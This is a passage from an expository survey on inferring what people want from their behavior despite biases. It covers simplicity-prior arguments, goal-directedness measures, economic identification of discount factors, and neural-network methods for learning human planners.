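The submitted draft derived a result of this kind by formally assuming that a function describing the person's biases is complex even given the policy. The reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, but later found the explanation in the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. In the published version, the claim is only a conjecture.

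### Charging for computing time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, which might seem to let the degenerate pairs off lightly. To choose an action, the greedy planner asks R_π about every available action in turn, and each time R_π has to run the whole policy to find out what the person would do. With 1,000 available actions, that means running the policy 1,000 times. An appendix to the paper considers two measures that charge for this, where ℓ is program length and t is running time:

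Kt(p, R) = min [ℓ(p) + ℓ(R) + log t]

KT(p, R) = min [ℓ(p) + ℓ(R) + t]

With base-2 logarithms, the thousand runs add about ten bits to the greedy pair's complexity under Kt, and far more under KT. They add nothing to the indifferent pair's, because its planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy once. Proposition 10 therefore extends Proposition 7 to the indifferent pair under both measures. It also covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner may read the reward function's source code, since a planner that recognizes the form of R_π can run the policy directly instead of querying the reward function a thousand times. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. They don't discuss negation here, but even if the sign changes doubled the running time, Kt would increase by only one bit.

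Limiting the complexity of one half of the pair doesn't help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has about the simplest possible planner. Requiring the two halves to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow hybrids of them. In one such hybrid, a commuter wants nothing on weekdays and wants to do exactly what they do on weekends. The planner would then contain the weekday part of the policy, and the reward function would contain the weekend part.

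### Would the argument also defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists also explain one thing with two, looking for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce E, every event in the history of the universe, so that L(C) = E. This equation also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the only law could be "then E happens", or the initial conditions could be E itself and the laws could do nothing. Both theories are nearly as short as the shortest real physics, because they can use that physics to specify E. The void theory implies that nothing would have changed if a government had posted its nuclear launch codes on the internet. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that Occam's razor fails in physics, so Kokotajlo doubted that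 the parallel argument shows it fails for people.

Kokotajlo located the gap at Conjecture 9. The sensible pair may be the shortest way to generate the policy, a possibility Kokotajlo called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The program for the indifferent pair has to contain the policy. If the shortest way to write the policy is "run the sensible planner on the sensible reward function", then the program for the indifferent pair is the program for the sensible pair plus a wrapper. An overseer that worked through programs from the shortest upward would find the sensible pair first. This is consistent with Proposition 7, which shows only that the wrapper is short.

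Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis, but he thought none of the reasons for Conjecture 9 counted much against it. He granted that the sensible pair is complex, but argued that so is anything else that generates human behavior, and only their relative complexity matters. The pair also contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. Nor did he think it mattered much that the search is unfinished, since physicists haven't finished theirs either.

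Armstrong's answer relied on the table of regrets, which he called the bias function. A sensible pair can generate both the policy and the bias function, so it must be at least as complex as the shortest program that generates both. Armstrong compared the policy to a picture and the bias function to a second, intricate picture. A compressed file that unzips into both pictures has to be larger than one that unzips into the first picture and a blank page, unless the second picture can be worked out from the first.

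Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, we can work out the second picture from the first by finding the shortest program for the policy and reading off its parts. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that nobody had found a simple way to do it and that this was evidence against it.

Kokotajlo's argument is logically stronger than Armstrong's. The evidence from failed searches is also weaker than Armstrong suggests, because "simple" here means short, and a short program can be very hard to find. But there is little reason to believe the hypothesis itself. Kokotajlo expected that a mature science of the brain would describe behavior with many components, none of them labeled "planner" or "reward function", and that people would then have to argue about which components an AI should serve and which it should try to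 improve on. If so, we could not tell what the commuter wants even from the shortest program for the commuter's policy. Kokotajlo also mentioned that the shortest program might run a simple universe until beings in it write out a person's entire policy in flaming letters. This possibility was one reason Kokotajlo preferred a prior that takes computing time into account.

Two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, so Armstrong was not much worried about those in particular. But other pairs almost as bad, such as the weekday-weekend hybrid, would take their place, and excluding those would take more bits. By the time an overseer had excluded them all, its designers would have specified the sensible pair by hand.

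Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also used the physics analogy. He argued that predicting what a person will do doesn't require splitting their behavior into wants and planning, just as predicting events doesn't require separating laws from initial conditions. The separation matters for counterfactuals, such as the question about the launch codes. Shah agreed with Kokotajlo that laws chosen for accuracy and brevity alone would probably answer those badly. If they answered them well, Shah would attribute that to the universe really running on laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. But he would be astonished to find that people really have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do.

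Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the laws of physics apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of the same laws acting on different conditions, whereas an overseer sees a planner applied to only one reward function, the person's own. This seems to be the best reason for treating the two cases differently, because it explains why physicists can test their division between laws and conditions but an overseer cannot test one between planner and reward function.

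Shah also argued that if many decompositions are about equally complex, the correct one is unlikely to be the simplest. Kokotajlo answered that the rivals are mostly the true theory with something added, so a search for short programs will reach the true theory first. This is a good answer for hybrids and wrappers, but it doesn't work for negation because, as the sugar example shows, in some languages the true account is the one with something added.

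Kokotajlo gave an example in which Occam's razor seems to show what someone wants. A person says they care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. We could say that they care and add an excuse for each of these facts, or we could say that they want to look as if they care. Most people would prefer the second, shorter explanation. But both explanations describe someone who more or less pursues what they want. We can use the razor to choose between them because we have already ruled out, without using it, the possibility that the person works against their own wants.

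### Measuring how goal-directed something is

Later work has used description length for a slightly different question: whether something has a goal at all. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's "telos" as the complexity of its behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behavior optimizes. A machine that does whatever it takes to make paperclips has a very high telos, because its behavior is intricate and its goal is simple. A pocket calculator has almost none, since any goal we could give it would only restate what it does. Humans fall somewhere in between. Every behavior optimizes the zero utility function, so that function would always be the simplest choice. To prevent this, the measure adds to each function's complexity the bits needed to pick out the actual behavior from all the behaviors that optimize that function.

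The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes a more developed measure in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, and uses it to argue against Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior can reveal a utility function. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where U is a candidate utility function, M fixes the agent's initial beliefs, and the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by the standard of U. A policy scores highly if some short goal exists that only long programs can pursue as well as π does. This deals with two of the degenerate readings. If U is zero, a trivial program does just as well as π, so the score is no better than about zero. If U rewards following π exactly, then U is as long as π and the subtraction again leaves nothing.

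The negated reading disappears as well, but for another reason. Kosoy's measure, like telos, depends only on how well the policy serves U, so it assumes that the planner doesn't aim at the opposite of what the agent wants. As a result, the measure also tends to count regular lapses as wants. A commuter who stops at the bakery every evening serves the doughnut goal very well and the eating-well goal badly, so if the bakery trips are intricate enough to count as goal-directed at all, the measure will favor the doughnut goal.

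Recovering the utility function takes further assumptions. Kosoy starts with an agent whose initial beliefs are already known and whose score is infinite, meaning that no computable policy could do as well. Kosoy conjectured that the utility function of such an ideal agent is essentially unique, then marked the conjecture as false in its original form, because a utility function can assign any value to what would follow an action the agent never takes. A repaired version may be true. Kosoy also acknowledges that the inference is likely to be exact only in the limit where the agent is already optimal, and that an optimal agent has nothing to gain from an assistant that pursues the same goals more competently. With a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the assistant's greater competence.

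Counting only program length causes a problem here too. A commenter pointed out that a program that searches through all possible plans can be very short, so a formidable agent might get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and regards the version that ignores computing time as a toy model. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a related difficulty for an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if an objective allows a shorter description of its behavior. A single yes-or-no decision, such as whether the commuter buys one doughnut, takes only one bit to describe, so an objective can't shorten the description.

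Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to calculate: how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimizing a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing actions at random. They trained a classifier to tell these two sources apart in 10,000 small simulated worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state forever. The result indicates only that a policy is probably good for some goal, and an overseer needs to know more than that. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a utility function helps to predict behavior. A policy that minimizes a utility function can score as highly on their measure as one that maximizes it, so the measure does not determine the sign of the utility function.

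Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that measuring it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Armstrong made a similar point to Kokotajlo about splitting a person into a planner and a reward function. On that view, a shorter program could at most be a more convenient description.

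### Which steps stand

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the unqualified claim that "it is not possible to infer preferences from our behavior alone". That is a theorem if nothing is assumed about the planner. With a simplicity prior, the result is less clear-cut. Propositions 7 and 8 are correct for any language in which the conversions can be written briefly, and ordinary languages seem to be of that kind. Conjecture 9 remains open, and Kokotajlo's alternative has not been refuted but has little support.

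Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right and the shortest program for the commuter's behavior contains a perfect account of their wants and weaknesses, an overseer can't identify that account just by preferring short programs. The same account with both signs reversed is at most slightly longer, and it may be shorter in another equally ordinary programming language. The overseer would still need to assume that people generally pursue what they want.

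## When can choices tell one bias from another?

If an overseer assumes that people generally pursue what they want and fall short only in one of a few known ways, behavior can rule out some models of how people choose, because each model predicts that people will never make certain choices. A perfectly rational commuter never plans to skip a doughnut and then buys it, unless they learn something in between. A commuter who looks only one day ahead never gives up a pleasure today for a benefit next month. To choose between models, the overseer needs a situation in which they predict different actions.

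### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

If someone discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward R after a delay of D days is worth R/(1 + D) to them, they will choose 10 dollars today (worth 10) over 15 dollars tomorrow (worth 7.5). But they will choose 15 dollars in eleven days (worth 15/12, or 1.25) over 10 dollars in ten days (worth 10/11, or about 0.91). Their choice reverses even though both offers involve waiting one more day for 5 more dollars.

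An exponential discounter can't switch preference between the 10 and the 15 from one offer to the other. With a daily discount factor of γ, the 15 is worth 1.5γ times as much as the 10 in both offers. If people choose without noise, a single reversal therefore rules out every value of γ.

The test needs many more choices when people choose noisily. Suppose people are Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1. The hyperbolic discounter then picks the distant 15 only 58% of the time, because both rewards are worth so little from ten days away. An exponential discounter who usually takes the 10 today must have a γ below 2/3, and picks the distant 15 slightly less than half the time. An overseer would typically need about two hundred of these choices to reach odds of twenty to one between the two accounts.

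Even then, it would have ruled out only one rival. Consider an exponential discounter with a γ of 0.95 who gets extra pleasure, worth 5, from receiving something on the day they choose it. To them, 10 today is worth 15 and 15 tomorrow is worth 14.25, so they pick the 10. In the distant pair, neither reward arrives on the day of the choice, so the values are 5.99 and 8.53 and they pick the 15. Their preference reverses just as the hyperbolic discounter's does, but without any mistake on their part.

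Larger sums can test this explanation. Between 100 dollars today and 150 tomorrow, the hyperbolic discounter still takes the smaller sum (100 against 75), while a same-day pleasure worth 5 is no longer enough to change the choice (105 against 142.5). But the pleasure may grow with the sum, so that a reward R is worth 1.5R today and γ^D R after D days. Dividing both values by 1.5 changes no choice and gives R today and (2/3)γ^D R later. These are the values in quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impulsive choice in which a present-bias factor, here 2/3, reduces the value of every reward that isn't immediate. For choices like these, the taste for same-day rewards therefore has the same formula as present bias.

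The two explanations can lead to different choices when people make plans. Someone who foresees the impulse and regards it as a weakness might pay now to lock in the distant 15, while someone who enjoys same-day rewards would keep the option open, since the immediate 10 will please them more on day ten. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that economists have taken demand for such commitments as evidence of present bias. They suggest building tests around this demand and around reversals, such as the economist Richard Thaler's example of people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. A refusal to pay would be hard to interpret, though, because people who don't foresee their impulses won't pay either. Someone who does pay may just like having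 things decided.

### Inferring tastes and biases together

Evans and colleagues, whose simulated walker drifts into a doughnut store on the way to a vegetarian cafe, used such walks to infer preferences and biases at the same time. They describe a walker by the value of each restaurant to them, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how steeply they discount, how noisily they choose, and their type. The type specifies whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they foresee their own change of heart (sophisticated) or don't (naive). If θ is one complete description of a walker, Bayes' rule gives

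P(θ | walk) ∝ P(walk | θ) × P(θ)

Evans and colleagues initially treated all values within chosen limits as equally likely. They also split each restaurant's value into what the walker receives on arrival and what comes one step later, so a doughnut can be tempting nearby and disappointing afterwards.

The walk into the doughnut store is informative because there are two identical doughnut stores. The walker skips the one closer to the start, takes the shortest route toward the cafe, and then enters the second store. Someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the first store, and someone who wanted the cafe would have kept walking. So the walker either chooses very noisily or is naive about their own future temptation. If naive, they must value the cafe more than the doughnut, since they set out for it, but not so much more that they could resist the doughnut when they got close.

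Another set of walks shows how much the inferred preference depends on the list of candidates. On two of three trips, the walker eats at the doughnut store. On the other, they take a long detour to the cafe that avoids passing the second store. The calculation gave a probability of 0.59 that this walker prefers the cafe, and the figure rises if high noise is given a lower prior probability. When time inconsistency was left off the list, the same trips indicated a preference for doughnuts, and the detour was treated as noise.

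Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgment. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This result is compatible with an even split, so it supports only the claim that people don't simply count visits.

In a different experiment, thirty-one people saw the walk into the second doughnut store, knew nothing else about the walker, and explained the walk in their own words. Most wrote that the walker either didn't know about the nearer store or preferred the second one, and fewer mentioned temptation. The calculation also favored ignorance and taste, because temptation explains the walk only if the values of the cafe and the doughnut fall within a narrow range. People rated temptation as the best explanation in an experiment where they had been told that the walker had accurate information about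 the restaurants and had evidence of the walker's tastes from already seeing the walker choose the cafe twice.

### What economists fix in advance

Economists have worked out in more detail what an overseer must assume. They study dynamic discrete choice, meaning repeated choices among a few options that also affect the future. Suppose a doughnut this evening makes tomorrow worth 2 less to the commuter. The log-odds of buying are then

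log [P(buy) / P(walk past)] = u − 2γ

where u is the immediate payoff from the doughnut compared with walking past. If the commuter buys 73% of the time, the left side is 1, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. A γ of 0.95 gives a u of 2.9, and a γ of 0 gives a u of 1. So a farsighted commuter who loves doughnuts and a shortsighted one who merely likes them behave identically.

This equation already depends on several assumptions. Taking the logarithm of the odds is correct only if the noise in people's choices follows a particular probability distribution. The 2 is correct only if the commuter has accurate beliefs about how they will feel tomorrow. u is measured against walking past, whose payoff is set to zero. Rawat and Rust explain that once researchers have fixed the discount factor, the noise distribution, people's beliefs and one reference payoff in every state, there are as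 many unknown payoffs as observed choice probabilities, so researchers can solve for all the payoffs.

The reference payoff has to hold in every state, so setting it to zero is a substantive assumption. Setting the payoff of walking past to zero on both ordinary and exhausting evenings assumes that exhaustion doesn't make the walk home any worse. Rawat and Rust warn that if this is false, the model will still fit the behavior perfectly, but the inferred payoffs will be wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may be too. Some settings offer a natural reference. In a study of serialized fiction that they describe, the researchers assumed that readers who abandon a story get nothing from it afterwards.

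Economists can also try to learn the discount factor instead of assuming it. For this they look for something that changes future payoffs and leaves the present payoff alone. The assumption that it leaves the present payoff alone is an exclusion restriction. Suppose the commuter sometimes has a race the next day, in which case a doughnut makes tomorrow worth 4 less instead of 2. On those evenings they buy only half the time, so the log-odds are 0:

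ordinary evening: u − 2γ = 1

evening before a race: u − 4γ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives γ = 0.5, and therefore u = 2. But if the thought of the race also takes 0.4 off the pleasure of eating the doughnut, the same choices give γ = 0.3. To conclude that γ = 0.5, an overseer would need some reason beyond the purchases themselves to believe that the thought of the race doesn't reduce that pleasure.

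Researchers have used this strategy with the expected resale price of textbooks and the expected quality of future video games. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that one exclusion restriction in general only narrows the discount factor γ to a finite set of values, though many had believed it was enough to determine γ. When a choice has effects over many periods, the equation can contain higher powers of γ and have several solutions. Without any restriction, every pattern of choices fits the model. An exclusion restriction makes the model testable because some patterns then fit no discount factor. But if the noise can follow almost any distribution, the data no longer rule out any discount factor between 0 and 1. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), applied studies rely on further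 restrictions, such as a particular formula for payoffs.

Comparing people may also help distinguish biases. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors. This is useful if the overseer has reason to think the experts want the same thing.

Present bias adds another unknown, the present-bias factor b. The commuter now gives tomorrow a weight of bγ, the day after that bγ², and so on. Abbring and colleagues prove that for any b and γ, some set of payoffs fits the observed choices exactly. The special taste for same-day rewards is one example. Two exclusion restrictions usually reduce the possible pairs of b and γ to a finite number, but the estimates are imprecise. Researchers can estimate the product bγ well, but have trouble separating b from γ. For example, a b of 0.7 with a γ of 0.9 gives tomorrow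 a weight of 0.63, and so does a b of 0.9 with a γ of 0.7. The two pairs differ only in how much weight they give to the days after tomorrow.

Abbring and colleagues also assume that people foresee their own present bias. An earlier study of women's decisions about mammograms allowed for people who only partly foresee it, but Abbring and colleagues report that the study's main proof of identification was "incorrect and incomplete."

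Even an overseer that knows which kind of bias a person has may not learn enough about what the person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people discount hyperbolically, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't determine the reward function well enough to identify the best policy. An overseer could therefore model the discounting correctly and still give bad advice.

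### Drivers who overlook the ice

Inattention can leave traces in behavior too. Banerjee and colleagues model a driver who first selects which objects to keep in mind and then plans perfectly for the simplified scene. The probability of keeping a set of objects C in mind is

P(C) ∝ exp(value of driving with C in mind − number of objects in C + bias)

The bias term adds a weight for each object of a given kind, so a driver who overlooks ice has a very negative weight for it.

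Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights for ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The drivers moved around a small grid and lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Using 125 trips per driver, the researchers recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the value of remembering the car usually outweighed the bias, and an overseer can learn about a bias only where it changes what the person does.

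They also tested whether standard IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice as one who likes it. They gave the IRL model one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between two cones, and also fitted its noise and discounting. The original driver used two icy patches between cones about equally often. The best-fitting IRL model used only the first, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach its destination. The choices favored a bias over a taste, but the taste was limited to those two bonuses. A reward function that could assign any value to any move, given the car's path so far, would have fitted the driving perfectly.

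In a more realistic simulator built from recorded traffic scenes, Banerjee and colleagues inferred three attentional biases for each of 215 simulated drivers, from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The estimates were close to the true values. However, the researchers already knew what the drivers wanted and which biases were possible, and they used the same model of attention to generate the driving and to interpret it. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

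### People who are still learning

Some mistakes come from inexperience. Someone new to a film service might watch westerns for a week before discovering that they prefer thrillers. If the service treated that first week's choices as their real preferences, it would keep recommending westerns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

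If the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks toward zero, it can learn which option is best but not how the person values the others. In the proof, a person picks the same option every time, say a thriller every night. They may like only thrillers, or they may like every genre equally. Their choices are the same in both cases, so any estimate of their values must be badly wrong in one of them. The observer can find the best option by assuming it is whatever the person chose last, but then it does no better than it would by imitating them.

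A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more, because they keep choosing worse options at rates that depend on how good those options are. Suppose they settle into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, and the observer knows that β is 1. Then thrillers are better than comedies by log 2, or about 0.69, and comedies are better than westerns by log 3, or about 1.10. If the person's opinions approach the truth quickly enough, the average error in the values inferred this way shrinks toward zero. The guarantee is weakest when the person rarely chooses some of the options. It is an open question whether similar guarantees hold for two other measures of error: how closely the inferred values reproduce the person's choice probabilities, and how well they identify the best option.

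Before it starts, the observer has to assume which of the two kinds of learner the person is. The more informative result also requires the person's opinions to converge on the truth, and a cognitive bias can prevent that indefinitely.

### Experimenting on the person

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. An example would be a commuter choosing among routes home, where success means arriving on time. For each route, the commuter has a range of plausible success rates. Each evening they draw one guess from each range and take the route with the highest guess. This rule, called Thompson sampling, leads them to try uncertain routes at first and usually to settle on a good one. The observer sees which route they take, but not whether they get home on time.

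Suppose the commuter has a static bias, meaning that they misperceive outcomes in a way that never changes. They register a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If a route's true success rate is μ, the rate they perceive is

uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.8, v = 0.1 and a true rate of 0.6, the biased commuter perceives a rate of 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52. An unbiased commuter whose route really succeeds 52% of the time perceives the same rate. If both start with the same beliefs, they have the same chance of taking each route on the first evening and the same chance of registering a success. They are therefore equally likely to hold any particular beliefs on the second evening. The same reasoning applies to every later evening, so the observer can never tell from their choices which commuter is biased.

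In simulations with up to 800 choices per person, two standard machine-learning classifiers and the best possible decision rule identified the biased users correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, also performed at chance.

A static bias does little damage when u is greater than v, because better routes still look better and the commuter can find the best one. If v is greater than u, the ranking reverses. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, a route that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 50% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70%. The commuter then tends to settle on the worse route and behaves exactly like an unbiased commuter for whom that route is better. An observer who could see when people arrived could tell the two commuters apart, so the impossibility depends on the outcomes being hidden.

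Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, biased users register every success correctly but often register failures as successes, more so as they grow more confident in an option. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck on an option that succeeded 50% of the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 choices, the biased users had about 17 times as much regret as unbiased ones.

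An observer can expose this bias by making an option fail every time and seeing whether the person gives it up. Suppose a person expects an option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures in a row, an unbiased person expects it to succeed about 23% of the time and will probably choose something else. A biased person who registered all 16 failures as successes expects it to succeed about 95% of the time and will probably choose it again.

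Biechy and colleagues simulated two versions of this test. When the observer also chose the person's option, 16 rounds were enough to identify the person's type about 95% of the time, far fewer than the 260 their proof guarantees will suffice. When people chose freely and the observer caused failures only after they picked the option, the same accuracy took 27 rounds. Unbiased people experienced about 10 forced failures in this version, instead of 16, because they soon stopped choosing the option.

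These figures assume an extreme confirmation bias, in which the simulated person starts the test correctly registering fewer than 3 failures in 10,000. When the person started by registering about one failure in nine, which is still a severe bias, the dictated test took about 24 rounds and the other version hadn't reached the target after 600. People who notice more of the failures lose confidence in the option and leave it, as an unbiased person would.

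The results leave two cases open.

| | Static bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Observer only watches | cannot identify the bias | unknown |
| Observer forces failures | no help if v = 0; unknown how much it helps if v > 0 | can identify the bias if it is strong enough |

When v is 0, biased and unbiased people both register every failure as a failure, so forcing failures doesn't help tell them apart. When v is above 0, the biased person mistakes some forced failures for successes and the two types begin to differ, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate by how much. They also suggest observing many people who face the same options, since the group's choices might make it possible to infer the true success rates. But a biased group can still look like an unbiased group in a different environment unless there is some limit on what those rates could be.

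None of these experiments involved human subjects. Habit, annoyance, or the suspicion of being tested could affect whether real people stay with a failing option. Staying may also be reasonable, since sixteen late trains during a strike are weak evidence about how the line runs in an ordinary month. Biechy and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B as a user, and it reported up to 35% of failures as successes when an option's track record had made it confident. This shows that a language model can display a similar bias, but not that the model describes people. As an observer given information about which failures were forced, Qwen3-4B classified at most about 68% of users correctly, although its confidence scores separated the two types much better than this accuracy suggests.

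Testing a real commuter this way would mean causing delays or inventing them. Biechy and colleagues write that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited," and that even 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive. They recommend low-stakes tests on consenting people, with counter-evidence those people can verify. These conditions seem right, but they weaken the experiment, because a person who knows the failures are staged has no reason to learn from them. Waiting for real failures isn't practical either, because an option that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 65,536 chance of failing on all of its next 16 attempts.

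A commuter might also keep taking a route by the river because they like the river. They would keep taking it even through 16 late arrivals, and the test would label them biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only within the class of models they assume, and that class doesn't include a preference for rivers. Likewise, the reversal between 10 and 15 dollars is evidence of hyperbolic discounting only if the list of candidate explanations leaves out a special taste for same-day rewards. An overseer could add either taste to its list and look for a new experiment to test it, but it would still be choosing among candidates that someone had decided to include.

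## Do better predictions of behavior give better estimates of what people want?

An overseer that chooses from a list of biases can't find a bias that isn't on the list, so researchers often suggest dropping the list and training a neural network to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this can't work if the network may learn any planner. It could still work with a few modest assumptions.

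*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has made a common error known as the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long work will take. An overseer that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

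### Learning the planner from examples

The network took a map and a reward function as input and produced a policy for moving around the map. When Shah and colleagues knew the rewards, they adjusted the network until its policies matched the demonstrator's. Once the network was trained, they could hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the policies matched.

Every version of the method relied on the assumption that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. This assumption is not enough to identify what the demonstrator wants, because someone who wants the opposite of R and always does the worst thing for that goal also plans in the same way everywhere. Each version therefore needed a further assumption.

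In one version, the overseer knows what the demonstrator wants on some of the maps. The network learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other, the overseer knows none of the rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to rational. The network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational agent on 7,000 simulated maps and then adjusted its planner and reward estimates together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator.

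Both are normative assumptions. Someone has to specify what the demonstrator wanted in 7,000 cases, which is easy in a simulation, or decide that training should start by assuming the demonstrator is rational and depart from that assumption only as far as the data require.

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators. Six were free of noise: a rational one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would go as intended, and one that underestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these. They scored each inferred reward function by the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

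The network averaged 89.5% when it learned the bias from known rewards and 86.4% when it started by assuming rationality. Networks trained to assume Boltzmann rationality and perfect rationality averaged 79.7% and 67.0%. Learning the bias therefore improved the average by about 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality, the better of the two usual assumptions.

However, the network was an imperfect planner. Replacing it with an exact calculation that assumed near-rationality raised the score for the rational demonstrator from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network. Their results for the six demonstrators without noise support this. The exact calculation beat both learned planners on all six, although its assumption about how they planned was wrong for five of them. But on the noisy version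 of the rational demonstrator, the exact calculation scored only 8.7%, while both learned planners scored about 91%.

The maps also made it easier to score well with the wrong model. Shah and colleagues suspect that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the overseer where that square is, even if the overseer's model is wrong, and that knowing this is enough to score well. An overseer can't rely on this when someone's bias keeps them from ever reaching what they want.

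### Good predictions, wrong wants

Shah and colleagues also removed the assumption of near-rationality and trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch. They then tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls on the maps changed. These are the results for the rational demonstrator.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Reward earned with the inferred reward function |
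|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation assuming near-rationality | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network started from rationality | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network with neither assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The network with neither assumption predicted all twelve demonstrators best, but its inferred rewards scored only 2.6% for each of them, which suggests that the rewards contained little information about what any demonstrator wanted. The exact calculation predicted worst, yet it gave the best rewards for every demonstrator without noise. Accuracy is a harsh measure here, because several moves are often equally good and a method gets no credit for choosing a different one. Even so, an engineer who chose the method with the best predictions would have learned the least about what the demonstrators wanted.

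As Christiano expected, better predictors imitate people better without giving better estimates of what they want. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, assuming known rewards and near-rationality slightly lowered predictive accuracy but made the inferred rewards useful.

The same limit applies to much larger predictive models. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz and their colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than established cognitive models did in nearly every experiment. Some psychologists objected that a model can predict people's choices without choosing the way people do. An overseer would object, even if Centaur did choose the way people do, that it outputs choices and doesn't mark which ones are mistakes. If we asked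 it what the commuter would buy from a thousand menus, we would get a much more detailed policy but would still have to separate the commuter's wants from lapses.

Many psychology experiments pay people in points or money. A researcher who assumes that participants wanted these rewards can use a model like Centaur to study how they fail to get them. But the researcher is again assuming that the rewards are known, and doesn't learn whether the same people want other things, such as doughnuts.

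A model that makes few errors in predicting behavior can also be badly wrong about what a person wants. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has the right goal but is wrong about the person's schedule on two days predicts only 98. An overseer that keeps the more accurate model will conclude that the person enjoys boring tasks.

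The details of behavior might still reveal the goal, since people don't study for an exam the way they read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but they note that language models that ignored grammatical structure have historically predicted the next word better than models built around it. They suggest that an overseer could concentrate on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, which in their example means giving day 100 more weight than the other 99 days. This would help, but the overseer would need some idea of what the person wants in order to know that day 100 is the important one.

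### What a wrong model costs

Steinhardt and Evans also calculated what happens when an overseer leaves out the right bias. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 no matter when she does it, finishing is worth an unknown amount R, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but Alice puts it off until the last possible day.

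An overseer that assumed Alice was rational apart from some noise was almost certain after six days that she didn't care about the paper (R below 1). When she finally wrote it, the overseer attributed her whole record to noise, and after nine days of observation its estimate of R was back to about where it had started. An overseer that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

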